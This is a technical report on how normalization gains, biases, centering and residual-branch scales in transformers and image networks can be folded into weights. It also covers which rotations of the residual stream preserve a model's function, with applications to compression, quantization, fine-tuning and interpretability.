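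So $A^{-1}B$ sends every vector to a multiple of itself. Only a constant times the identity matrix does that, so the fraction must be the same for every $x$. Therefore $A$ stretches all vectors equally, which makes it a rotation times a constant.

Real implementations also add a small constant $\epsilon$ under the square root. This breaks the scaling symmetry, because doubling the stream no longer exactly doubles the divisor. As Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, rotations still work because the divisor depends only on the vector's length. The remaining symmetries, once the gains are folded into the weights, are the rotations.

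The gain has to be folded into $W$ before the rotation. Rotating $x = (3, 4)$ by the matrix $Q$ from the earlier examples gives $(-1.4, 4.8)$, and the division turns this into $(-0.396, 1.358)$. The folded weights $(2, 0.5)$ become $(2, 0.5)\,Q^\top = (0.8, 1.9)$, and the result is 2.263 as before. If we instead leave the gain in place and rotate only $W$, which becomes $(-0.2, 1.4)$, the gain multiplies mixtures of the original coordinates and the result is 1.109.

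*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) works out which rotations remain possible when the gains are kept as separate vectors. If the gains in even one layer are all different, only rotations that reorder coordinates and flip their signs remain. If two coordinates have equal gains in every layer, rotations within the plane they span are also possible. Trained gains are unlikely to match exactly, so the gains of a model in its original form appear to fix every axis.

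Carlini and colleagues avoid that conclusion while keeping each gain $D$ in place. They replace the reading matrix $W$ with $WDQ^\top D^{-1}$, which in the example gives the row $(0.4, 3.8)$ and the correct answer of 2.263. The restriction to reordering and sign flips therefore arises from not letting the weights compensate for the gain, and is not a property of the function the model computes.

Verma, Murray and Duh (2026) wanted to use changes of basis other than rotations in *DOTRESIZE*, a method that narrows language models by merging coordinates. They factor an invertible matrix $T$ into a rotation $Q$ and a triangular matrix $R$, apply $Q$ before the normalization and $R$ after it, and then undo $T$. The triangular part cancels because $RT^{-1} = R(QR)^{-1} = Q^\top$, so the stream only undergoes a rotation, although they describe this as extending the invariance from rotations to any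 invertible map. The factorization is still useful in practice for extracting a rotation from $T$. Without it, Verma and colleagues found that their method failed because it no longer preserved the normalization.

### Centering and the all-ones direction

In matrix form, LayerNorm also has a centering step $M$ and a bias $b$:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \mathrm{diag}(g)\,N(Mx) + b, \qquad M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

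where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector whose coordinates all equal 1. The gain and bias fold into the next matrix and its bias as before. The centering matrix $M$ comes before the division, so it has to go the other way, into the matrices that write to the stream.

This works because adding the same number to every coordinate of $x$ has no effect on LayerNorm's output. In a pre-norm transformer, every sublayer and the unembedding read the stream through a LayerNorm, so nothing in the network uses the stream's mean. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) used this fact to show that any such model is equivalent to one with RMSNorm. The stream keeps a mean of zero throughout if the initial embedding and the output of every sublayer have a mean of zero, which these replacements ensure:

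$$W_E \to MW_E, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to MW_{\text{out}}, \qquad b_{\text{out}} \to Mb_{\text{out}}.$$

Multiplying by $M$ subtracts each column's mean from its entries. For example, a column $(1, 2, 6)$ becomes $(-2, -1, 3)$. The sublayer then adds multiples of $(-2, -1, 3)$ to the stream instead of multiples of $(1, 2, 6)$, so the next LayerNorm no longer has to remove their mean.

Before this change, a rotation commutes with LayerNorm's centering and division only if it sends the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$ to itself or to $-\mathbf{1}$, a condition that Carlini and colleagues include in their proof. In GPT-2 Small, whose stream has 768 coordinates, this condition still leaves 293,761 of a rotation's 294,528 continuous parameters free. Once the stream is centered, it has no component along $\mathbf{1}$, and any rotation is allowed.

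### When LayerNorm can become RMSNorm exactly

The 2023 result covered only pre-norm transformers. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for any network. It starts at a LayerNorm and traces its input backwards. When it reaches a linear layer, it centers that layer's columns and stops. It continues past any multiplication by a single number, and at an addition it follows every branch. If it reaches a ReLU, a softmax or a concatenation of vectors, it cannot guarantee a mean of zero and the fold fails. The centered outputs must also reach only LayerNorms, because any other layer would receive different values.

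The table gives their counts for several models. The last column allows extra centering steps where the backward search fails.

| Model | LayerNorms | Exactly replaceable | Replaceable with added centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| OPT | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| ViT (images) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| BERT | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| VMamba (images) | 51 | 0 | 36 |

The procedure can replace none of GPT-2's LayerNorms because each takes its input from a stream that starts with the embedding, which the procedure does not treat as a linear layer. Adding one centering step after the embedding makes all 25 replaceable. After training, one can instead subtract the mean from each stored embedding, as Ashkboos and colleagues do. This gives exactly the same result as the centering step, because looking up an embedding amounts to multiplying the embedding matrix by a one-hot vector.

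The conversion reduced running time by 2 to 12 percent on models including GPT-2, BERT and OPT, with the same outputs. It can also be exact during training if the network recenters the weights at every step. Dropout makes it inexact because it sets random coordinates to zero between the linear layer and the LayerNorm, and the remaining ones no longer average zero. In a translation experiment with dropout, the converted network performed slightly worse than LayerNorm and better than ordinary RMSNorm.

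Folding the centering is different from leaving it out, because a model trained with ordinary RMSNorm never subtracts the mean and its sublayers can use the mean like any other information in the stream. Guo and colleagues found some benefit from centering in small fully connected networks, where it kept the size of the last layer's input within a narrower range during training. The effect on accuracy seems small. On a 100-class image task, LayerNorm reached 57.3 percent, RMSNorm 57.1 percent and the converted version 57.8 percent.

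Centering remains common outside language models. According to *Bug or Feature²*, classical vision transformers still use LayerNorm, and many image generators use group normalization, which centers and rescales each group of coordinates separately. Guo and colleagues' procedure extends to group normalization by centering the weights within each group.

### Biases inside and around attention

LayerNorm's bias adds a constant vector to the queries, keys and values. In the LayerNorm before the unembedding, the bias adds a fixed amount to each token's score. Some of these constants can be moved further through attention, and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) works out where each one ends up.

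An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, with weights $a_j$ that sum to one. If every value vector includes the same bias $b_V$, then

$$\sum_j a_j(v_j + b_V) = \sum_j a_j v_j + b_V.$$

The value bias $b_V$ passes through unchanged, whatever the attention weights are, so $W_O b_V$ can be added to the bias of the output matrix $W_O$. The key bias $b_K$ has no effect, because it adds the same number, $q^\top b_K$, to every score for a given query $q$, and the softmax that turns scores into weights depends only on the differences between them. The query bias matters because its contribution to each score depends on the key.

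Namazifar and colleagues checked this by replacing the biases of RoBERTa-large, a trained language model, with random numbers between $-5$ and 5. The original model's accuracy on a sentiment task was 96.4 percent. Replacing the key biases did not change it, while replacing the query biases lowered it to 70.1 percent and replacing the value biases to 49.1 percent.

Both simplifications have exceptions in current models. With rotary position encoding, the key bias contributes $q^\top R(\tau)b_K$ to the attention score, where $\tau$ is the distance between the tokens. This term varies across keys, so it no longer cancels in the softmax.

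The value bias's contribution is no longer constant if the attention weights do not sum to one. This happens in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, which adds a learned number for each head to the softmax denominator. The number acts as a "sink" that takes up part of the attention. *Heads of Security* (2026) confirms that GPT-OSS then discards the sink's share without rescaling the other weights. A derivation by gokamoda (2026) shows that a sink with share $s$ reduces the value bias's contribution to $(1-s)\,W_O b_V$. If the sink takes 40 percent of the attention for one token and 10 percent for another, the bias contributes 60 percent of its full size to the first and 90 percent to the second, which no fixed output bias can reproduce. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with a learned number in the denominator.

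In such a model, the bias of the preceding LayerNorm can still fold into the value bias, but moving the value bias past the attention weights would be a mistake. TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module, which prepares models for interpretability work, includes a function that moves value biases into output biases. This step is exact only when the attention weights sum to one.

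Biases can also be written as weights. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues noted that one can add a coordinate that always equals 1 and store the biases as the weights on that coordinate. Their analysis left out normalization. If the extra coordinate is in the residual stream, RMSNorm divides it by a number that changes with the input, so the sublayer no longer receives a constant. Adding the coordinate after the division avoids this.

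### Batch normalization

After training, batch normalization can be folded away completely, including the division that LayerNorm and RMSNorm have to keep. But because the layer used each batch's statistics during training, the deployed network differs from the one that was trained. Guo and colleagues note that performance can drop sharply when the training batches are small or the new inputs come from a different distribution.

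Batch normalization measures the variance of each coordinate separately, so during training it also depends on the axes in a way that the division in RMSNorm does not. Folding removes this dependence from the finished network, but in a typical image network the ReLU right after the batch normalization still ties the computation to the same axes.

### Rotating real language models

Two compression methods from 2024 use these folds on large language models. Ashkboos and colleagues call the rotation symmetry described earlier "computational invariance." Their method, SliceGPT, absorbs the gains and the centering, then rotates the stream so that its coordinates are principal components, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It deletes the coordinates with the least variation. In LLaMA-2 70B, SliceGPT removed up to 25 percent of the parameters while keeping 99 percent of the model's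 zero-shot task performance.

The best rotation differs from one layer to the next, but the residual connection requires a shared one. SliceGPT therefore places an extra matrix on the residual connection to convert between the bases of neighbouring blocks. The matrix adds some computation, though less as the residual stream gets narrower.

Engineers still use the same invariance to compress newer models. All rotations are equivalent until directions are deleted, but the choice of rotation affects the model that remains. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* chooses which directions to delete by both their variation and their effect on the model's output. At a 10 percent reduction of Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the divergence between the original and compressed models' predictions from 0.75 to 0.40.

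*QuaRot* uses a rotation for almost the opposite purpose. Storing activations with only 4 bits works poorly when a few coordinates are far larger than the others, because the range has to cover the large ones and leaves too little precision for the rest. QuaRot absorbs the gains and then applies a randomized Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same absolute value, which spreads each large coordinate over the whole vector. In the notation used here, the key matrix changes as

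$$W_K \to W_K\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,Q^\top.$$

With QuaRot's 4-bit weights, activations, and stored keys and values, LLaMA-2 70B kept 99 percent of its zero-shot performance. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by at most 0.47. QuaRot could not fold every rotation into the weights. A nonlinearity prevents this inside the feed-forward unit, and the rotary encoding prevents it for queries and keys, so the model has to compute those rotations each time it runs.

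The performance losses in both methods come from deleting coordinates or rounding numbers. The folds and rotations are exact, apart from floating-point error. They can also make a model wider. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns to place the stream inside a larger one without changing the model's function.

### What a model's outputs reveal about its weights

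The same algebra limits what an outsider can learn about a model. Companies offer many language models only through an API, which returns outputs but not the weights. Carlini and colleagues used such outputs to recover the unembedding matrix of two older OpenAI models, up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make this harder.

They also proved that nobody can recover the unembedding matrix exactly from outputs alone, because rotating the residual stream and compensating in the weights changes that matrix but not the outputs.

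An observer can in principle recover the combined matrix $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ up to a rotation. The division in the last normalization layer places every hidden vector on a sphere. The gain stretches the sphere along the coordinate axes into an ellipsoid, and the unembedding stretches and turns it again. An observer who sees enough outputs can work out the shape of the final ellipsoid, which determines the matrix except for a rotation of the original sphere, because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-14M, a very small open model, but the calculation grows too quickly with width to be practical for large models. For a stream of 2,048 coordinates, an unknown invertible matrix leaves about 4.2 million numbers undetermined, compared with about 2.1 million for an unknown rotation.

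*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the ellipsoid as a signature to identify which model produced a set of outputs. The outputs can also show which kind of normalization a model uses. LayerNorm's centering removes one dimension, so the differences between a LayerNorm model's outputs span one dimension fewer than the width of its stream. Carlini and colleagues used this to distinguish GPT-2 and Pythia, which center, from LLaMA, which does not.

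However, no such method can separate the final gain from the unembedding. For example, a gain of $(2, 0.5)$ followed by weights of $(1, 1)$ gives the same output for every input as a gain of $(1, 1)$ followed by weights of $(2, 0.5)$.

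## Scales on the residual branch in LayerScale and ReZero

The gains in the previous section rescale a sublayer's input. Some networks also rescale its output just before adding it to the residual stream. No weight matrix comes between this scale and the addition, so the scale has to fold backwards, into the matrix that produced the output.

### Why designers scale the branch

Small effects compound in a very deep network. Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, illustrate this with a toy network of $L$ layers. Each layer holds a single number, and all layers share a weight $w$ and a scale $\alpha$:

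$$x_L = (1 + \alpha w)^L\, x_0.$$

If $w$ and $\alpha$ are both 1, every layer doubles its input, and 50 layers multiply it by about $10^{15}$. A slight change in $w$ then changes the output enormously, so training has to take tiny steps. If $\alpha$ is 0, the output equals the input at any depth. The gradient for $w$ is then zero because it is proportional to $\alpha$, but the gradient for $\alpha$ is generally nonzero. The first training step therefore changes only $\alpha$, and later steps can change both.

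ReZero applies this idea to real networks. Each layer gets one learned number, which starts at zero:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha f(x).$$

In the transformer version, the attention and feed-forward units of a layer share this number, and neither uses LayerNorm.

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, kept the normalization and gave each coordinate its own number. They called the method LayerScale:

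$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\, f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)).$$

All entries of $\lambda$ start at the same small value, which is 0.1 for networks of up to 18 blocks, $10^{-5}$ for 24 blocks and $10^{-6}$ for deeper networks. In image networks, a coordinate of the hidden vector is usually called a channel.

### Results in 2020 and 2021

With ReZero, Bachlechner and colleagues trained fully connected networks of up to 10,000 layers and transformers of 128 layers. They also counted the training steps 12-layer transformers needed to reach a fixed quality at predicting Wikipedia text. A post-norm transformer needed 13,690 steps, and ReZero needed 8,800. When $\alpha$ started at 1 instead of 0, the same ReZero architecture needed 14,506 steps, so the speedup depended on the initial value. At the end of training, all three versions predicted equally well.

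Touvron and colleagues compared several scales on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark with 1,000 classes. The original ReZero recipe did not converge on their image transformers, so they added back LayerNorm and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Blocks | No scale | One number, starting at 0 | One number, starting small | One number per channel, starting small |
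|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| 18 | 80.7 | 80.1 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| 24 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| 36 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.9 |

Using a separate scale for each channel made almost no difference at 12 and 18 blocks but added 1.3 percentage points of accuracy at 24 and 36. The 36-block network reached 82.7 percent even when these scales started at zero, so most of the improvement at that depth came from having a vector of scales rather than from their exact initial value. In the 36-block network with LayerScale, each sublayer's addition to the residual stream was on average about 20 percent as large as the stream itself, and this proportion varied less between layers than without LayerScale.

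Image models still use LayerScale. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) uses it with an initial value of $10^{-6}$ in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design choices from transformers. Its successor, ConvNeXt V2, omits it. Users of MMPretrain, a library of image models, are told to set the initial value to 0 for that version, which turns LayerScale off rather than starting a learned scale at zero. *Next-Embedding Prediction Makes Strong Vision Learners* (2025) keeps LayerScale because it stabilizes pretraining, although it slows fine-tuning somewhat. ConvNeXt and the 2025 model both use a vector of scales rather than ReZero's single number.

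*ViT-5* (2026) advises against combining LayerScale with gated feed-forward units, at least in image transformers of up to 449 million parameters, because the combination noticeably reduced accuracy. Its explanation is that both suppress channels and together leave too few active. The paper calls LayerScale "static gating", but this report calls it a gain because its values are fixed after training.

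### Folding the scale into the last matrix

A transformer's sublayers normally end in a weight matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ and a bias $b_{\text{out}}$, so the upstream fold derived earlier applies. The matrix becomes $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)W_{\text{out}}$ and the bias becomes $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)b_{\text{out}}$, which means that each entry of $\lambda$ multiplies one row of the matrix and one entry of the bias. For example, let $z$ be the vector that reaches the matrix, and take

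$$W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_{\text{out}} = (1, 0), \quad z = (1, 1), \quad \lambda = (0.1, 0.5).$$

The sublayer outputs $(4, 7)$, and scaling gives $(0.4, 3.5)$. The folded version has rows $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(1.5, 2)$ and bias $(0.1, 0)$, and it outputs $(0.4, 3.5)$ directly.

Touvron and colleagues point out that LayerScale therefore does not change which functions a network can compute. The differences in their table and the drop in accuracy in *ViT-5* must come from how the networks train.

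Matrices that read the stream later cannot absorb $\lambda$, because they receive the sum of the old stream and the new output, and rescaling their columns would also rescale the old stream. A pre-norm gain, by contrast, can only be folded forward, into the matrices that follow it.

The fold fails if the sublayer does not end in a free linear map. This can happen in several ways:

- **The branch ends in a normalization.** In $x + \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,\mathrm{Norm}(f(x))$, the division separates $\lambda$ from the last matrix. The next section covers this case.
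- **The branch ends in a nonlinearity.** ReLU lets positive scales through to the matrix before it, but a learned scale can become negative. GELU lets no scale through except 1.
- **Several layers share the last matrix.** If their scales differ, each layer needs its own copy of the matrix before folding.

ConvNeXt avoids all of these. In the implementation by MindCV, another library of image models, the block multiplies the output of its last linear layer directly by the scale before adding the result to the stream.

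### One number or a vector

Neither ReZero's number nor LayerScale's vector ties the network's function to particular axes, but the reasons differ. A single number commutes with every matrix:

$$Q(\alpha v) = \alpha(Qv).$$

One can rotate the residual stream of a ReZero network by rotating $W_{\text{out}}$, without changing $\alpha$ or folding it into the weights, because $\alpha$ scales every direction equally.

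A vector, like the diagonal matrix $D$ in the first two-dimensional example, does not commute with rotations unless all its entries are equal. LayerScale is harmless to the function only because the matrix before it can compensate. One can fold $\lambda$ into $W_{\text{out}}$ and rotate the result. If no entry of $\lambda$ is zero, one can also leave $\lambda$ in place and replace $W_{\text{out}}$ with

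$$\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)^{-1}\,Q\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,W_{\text{out}},$$

with the same change to the bias. Multiplying this by $\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)$ gives $Q\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)W_{\text{out}}$, the rotated output. Without a free matrix there, the vector would single out the axes, but a single number still would not.

A residual branch that ends in ReLU shows that being foldable and favouring no axis are separate properties. ReLU's outputs are never negative, so a scale of $-0.5$ applied after it cannot be folded into the weights before the ReLU. The scale still commutes with every rotation because it is a single number. The ReLU makes the axes in such a network special, whatever the scale.

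### Rescaling vectors in fine-tuning

Engineers also add learned scales to trained networks. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced (IA)³, which adapts a language model to a new task by freezing its weights and training only three scaling vectors in each block. Blocks that also attend to a second sequence, as in translation models, get two more. All entries start at 1, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

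| Vector | Where it acts | What can absorb it |
|---|---|---|
| $l_k$ | Keys | Rows of the key matrix, or of the query matrix |
| $l_v$ | Values | Rows of the value matrix, or columns of attention's output matrix |
| $l_{\text{ff}}$ | Hidden activations of the feed-forward unit, after the nonlinearity | Columns of the feed-forward unit's last matrix |

Attention uses keys only in dot products with queries, and values only in weighted sums, so the key vector can also move to the queries and the value vector to the output matrix. In a model with rotary position encoding, the key vector must act before the encoding to fold, unless the two coordinates in each rotated pair have the same scale.

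All three vectors can merge permanently into weight matrices, as the original paper states, so they add no computation when the model runs. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to fine-tuning methods, says the same of the key and value vectors but incorrectly counts the feed-forward vector as a remaining overhead. The nonlinearity does prevent that vector from folding backwards into the unit's first matrix, but the next matrix can absorb it, just as it would absorb a pre-norm gain. The guide's pseudocode multiplies the rescaled activations by this matrix in the next step. In a gated feed-forward unit, the vector can also fold backwards into the up matrix, whose output does not pass through the nonlinearity.

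Folding the vectors into the weights commits the weights to a single task. If the vectors stay separate, one copy of the model can process requests for several tasks in the same batch by multiplying each request's activations by the vectors for its task.

(IA)³ keeps the weights frozen during fine-tuning, so its vectors can be folded into them only afterward. This makes the choice of axes matter. If we rotate a model's value vectors and compensate in the output matrix, the model computes the same function, but $l_v$ now scales different directions, so fine-tuning can reach a different set of models. The feed-forward vector doesn't have this ambiguity, because the nonlinearity before it already fixes the axes.

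In the original 2022 experiments, (IA)³ was the only method tested that beat full fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model. A recipe built on it reached 72.4 percent accuracy on held-out tasks with an 11-billion-parameter model, compared with 66.6 percent for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was given examples in its prompt. *SynMOE* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models of code, still describes (IA)³ in its background section, and *PEFT-Bench* (2025) covers it in a benchmark of fine-tuning methods. *PEFT-Bench* also describes LNTuning, which trains only the parameters of normalization layers, and BitFit, which trains only biases. In a pre-norm transformer, the gains and biases that these methods train can usually be folded as well.

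### Rotating the channels of image networks

Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the axes of the stream matter to a person trying to interpret an image network. They used network dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues that looks for channels matching human concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each channel, the method marks the places in a set of labelled images where the channel's activations are in their top 0.5 percent. The channel counts as interpretable if the overlap between these places and the areas labelled with a concept exceeds 4 percent of their combined area.

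Godfrey and colleagues then rotated the channels by increasing amounts, up to a full random rotation, and counted interpretable units again at each step. They did this for three networks trained on ImageNet:

| Network | ReLU after adding to the stream? | Interpretable units under rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fall |
| ResNet-50 without that ReLU | No | Stay about the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rise |

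ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, applies ReLU to the residual stream after each addition. The restriction to permutations and positive scales therefore applies to the stream, and the fall in the count is consistent with that restriction. Without that ReLU, dense matrices read from and write to the stream, so nothing in the finished network's function favours the stream's axes, and the count stays flat as expected. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves but used existing weights for the ordinary one.

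The ConvNeXt almost certainly used LayerScale. Godfrey and colleagues describe the model as the counterpart of ResNet-50 and took its weights from timm, a public library of image models. Liu and colleagues trained the ConvNeXt of that size with LayerScale, and a copy of timm's ConvNeXt code on Hugging Face enables it by default. A separate scale for every channel therefore did not make single channels more interpretable than random directions.

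This is weak evidence about LayerScale itself, because ConvNeXt's architecture favours the axes for another reason. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.convnext* shows that each block begins with a depthwise convolution, which applies a separate 7-by-7 filter to each channel. No dense matrix comes between the stream and these filters, so rotating the stream would mix channels that need different filters, and the layers after the filters could not in general undo this.

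If the axes were arbitrary, rotation should leave the count unchanged on average, so a rise, like a fall, suggests that the axes differ from random directions. In ConvNeXt, they seem to line up with human concepts less well than random directions do. This effect does not require LayerScale, since Godfrey and colleagues also found a rise at a convolutional layer inside the blocks of the modified ResNet-50.

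Both networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50, whichever axes Godfrey and colleagues used, so rotation could not reduce the count by as much. A vision transformer would allow a cleaner test of LayerScale, because its sublayers read the stream through dense matrices. One could train it with and without LayerScale and compare how the number of interpretable units changes under rotation.

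## Gains that cannot be folded because of where they sit

A pre-norm gain folds forward into the matrices applied to its output, and LayerScale folds backward into the matrix that produced its input. Some networks apply the same kind of vector where a division, a skip connection or a shared matrix prevents folding. The gain is still a fixed vector, but in these positions it makes the computation depend on the coordinate axes.

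### Post-norm and the skip connection

In a post-norm transformer, the stream itself passes through every normalization. Let $n$ be the vector after the division, $D$ the diagonal matrix of gains, and $F$ the next sublayer. The next normalization then receives

$$Dn + F(Dn).$$

The matrices at the start of $F$ can absorb $D$, but the skip connection carries $Dn$ directly to the addition, with no matrix to absorb $D$. Moving $D$ backward would take it through a division, as would moving it forward past the addition.

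To find which rotations survive, suppose we rotate the vector entering one division by $R$ and the vector entering the next by $R'$, and let the gain change from $D$ to $D'$. The skip connection now carries $D'Rn$. It should carry $R'Dn$, so $R' = D'RD^{-1}$ (for gains without zeros). This matrix is a rotation only if

$$R\,D^2R^\top = D'^2,$$

which means that $RD^2R^\top$ has to be diagonal. The columns of $R$ are eigenvectors of that matrix. If the gains all differ in size, a diagonal matrix with those entries has no eigenvectors except along the coordinate axes, so $R$ can only reorder coordinates and flip signs. Coordinates whose gains have equal size can still rotate among themselves.

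With the earlier $Q$ and the $D$ that doubles the first coordinate,

$$QD^2Q^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2.08 & 1.44 \\ 1.44 & 2.92 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the nonzero 1.44 rules $Q$ out. In a pre-norm network the same rotation and gain caused no trouble, because a dense matrix could absorb $DQD^{-1}$. Here that matrix would have to pass through a division, and it does not preserve lengths.

The bias of a post-norm layer folds completely. On the skip connection it only adds a constant, which can be added to the output bias of the next sublayer instead. Each matrix that takes the stream as input maps the bias to another constant, which can be added to that matrix's own bias.

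BERT, a 2018 language model with post-norm blocks, uses LayerNorm, whose centering step also rules out flipping the signs of only some coordinates. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* shows that with explicit gains, the only remaining symmetries are reorderings and a single sign flip of the whole vector. In the paper's tests, reordering the coordinates of BERT-base and adjusting the weights to match changed no output score by more than 0.00003. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which also uses LayerNorm, changed scores by as much as 106.

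### Gamma Migration in BERT

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, ran into this obstacle while storing BERT's activations at low precision. A few coordinates of each LayerNorm's output were far larger than the rest, and the gain vector had its largest entries at the same coordinates. They therefore removed the gain from the layer and quantized the milder vector

$$\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \frac{b_i}{g_i}.$$

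Multiplying this by $g_i$ gives back the ordinary output. The next weight matrix absorbs that multiplication on its path, but on the skip connection Wei and colleagues had to keep the gain as an explicit parameter. Their method, Gamma Migration, therefore moves the gain out of the layer without eliminating it. The amount of computation stays about the same.

In a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, moving the gain out of the LayerNorms made the 6-bit activations closer to the originals. Across the LayerNorms after the model's 12 attention units, the cosine similarity between the two was 93.3 to 98.6 percent with the gain included and 98.7 to 99.4 percent without it. The weights that absorbed the gain changed little in accuracy, with a similarity of 99.95 percent before the change and at least 99.90 percent after it.

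The gain is not always the best vector to move, because it does not always match the pattern of large activations. *Outlier Suppression+* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore computes a separate scale and shift for each coordinate. The shift matters when large coordinates have opposite signs. In the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, one coordinate ranged from $-97$ to $-58$ and another from 5.7 to 43, and centering each coordinate reduced the overall range from 140 to 40. The following matrices absorb both corrections in pre-norm models, but in post-norm models the skip connection needs its own multiplication and addition.

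### What *BERT Busters* measured

A few of these post-norm gains belong to coordinates that the model depends on heavily. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) examined the last LayerNorm of each block and flagged coordinates whose gain and bias both lay at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. They loosened these thresholds for two of the six models. In BERT-base, they flagged coordinates 308 and 381. Wei and colleagues also saw an unusually large gain at coordinate 308.

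Kovaleva and colleagues then set the gain and bias of the flagged coordinates to zero in every layer and measured the loss at predicting hidden words in Wikipedia text. As a control, they zeroed the same number of parameters at other, randomly chosen coordinates and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

| Model | Parameters zeroed | Loss before | Loss, flagged coordinates zeroed | Loss, random coordinates zeroed |
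|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 3.21 | 2.04 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 5.49 | 2.29 |

Zeroing the parameters of a single coordinate could cause much of the damage. In RoBERTa, zeroing the 24 parameters of the most important coordinate raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23.

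In a post-norm network, zeroing a gain and its bias removes the coordinate from the residual stream, so it is missing from both the skip connection and the next sublayer's input. In a pre-norm network, this would only remove the coordinate from one sublayer's input. The table therefore measures how much the model relies on the information in these coordinates.

The damage is weaker evidence for a privileged basis than it looks, because the controls were other coordinates, not random directions. If a model stored something vital along a direction that isn't aligned with any coordinate, deleting that direction would do just as much damage. The large values themselves are better evidence, because they are concentrated in single coordinates, which would be very unlikely in a randomly rotated basis.

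The experiment also can't show that unfoldable gains cause outlier dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar effect when they zeroed rows of the matrices that write to the residual stream in GPT-2, a pre-norm model whose gains can be folded. Two published copies of BERT-base had outliers at different positions and with opposite signs. This is consistent with the algebra, which fixes a set of axes for the architecture but doesn't distinguish any axis from the others.

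The rest of the network can also learn to make up for deleted outlier coordinates. Deleting both of BERT-base's after fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 27.9 percentage points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Deleting them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.4 points.

### Gains on a normalized output

Some newer models leave the skip connection alone but normalize what a sublayer adds to it:

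$$x \leftarrow x + D\,N(F(x)).$$

This looks like LayerScale with a division inserted, and the division stops the gain from folding into the sublayer's last matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Later matrices can't absorb the gain either, because their input is the sum of the new output and the old stream.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that rotating $W_{\text{out}}$ no longer rotates the addition, because $DR \neq RD$ in general. Changing the gain as well helps only a little. If $z$ is the vector that reaches the last matrix, a rotated stream needs the addition $RD\,N(W_{\text{out}}z)$. A rotation passes through the division in $N$, so rotating $W_{\text{out}}$ by $A$ and changing the gain to $D'$ gives $D'A\,N(W_{\text{out}}z)$. Setting $D'A = RD$ and multiplying each side by its own transpose gives $RD^2R^\top = D'^2$, the same condition as for post-norm.

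The normalized outputs form an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes, like the one at a model's final normalization. Rotating the stream tilts the ellipsoid, and no diagonal gain can produce a tilted one.

Since all sublayers share the stream, two coordinates can mix only if their output gains match in size in every layer. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport* checked for such matches in five published models with ordinary pre-norm gains. Single layers had up to 345 coordinates with tied values, but no two coordinates were tied in every normalization layer of any model. If output gains behave similarly, the coordinates can only be reordered or have their signs flipped.

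Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both the input and the output of each sublayer, and only the input gains can be folded. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the output, so its sublayers read the stream unnormalized. The normalization before the unembedding still limits the stream's symmetries to rotations and an overall scale, and the output gains further restrict which rotations are allowed. Most other large open-weight families remain pre-norm. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats Qwen3, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 as pre-norm.

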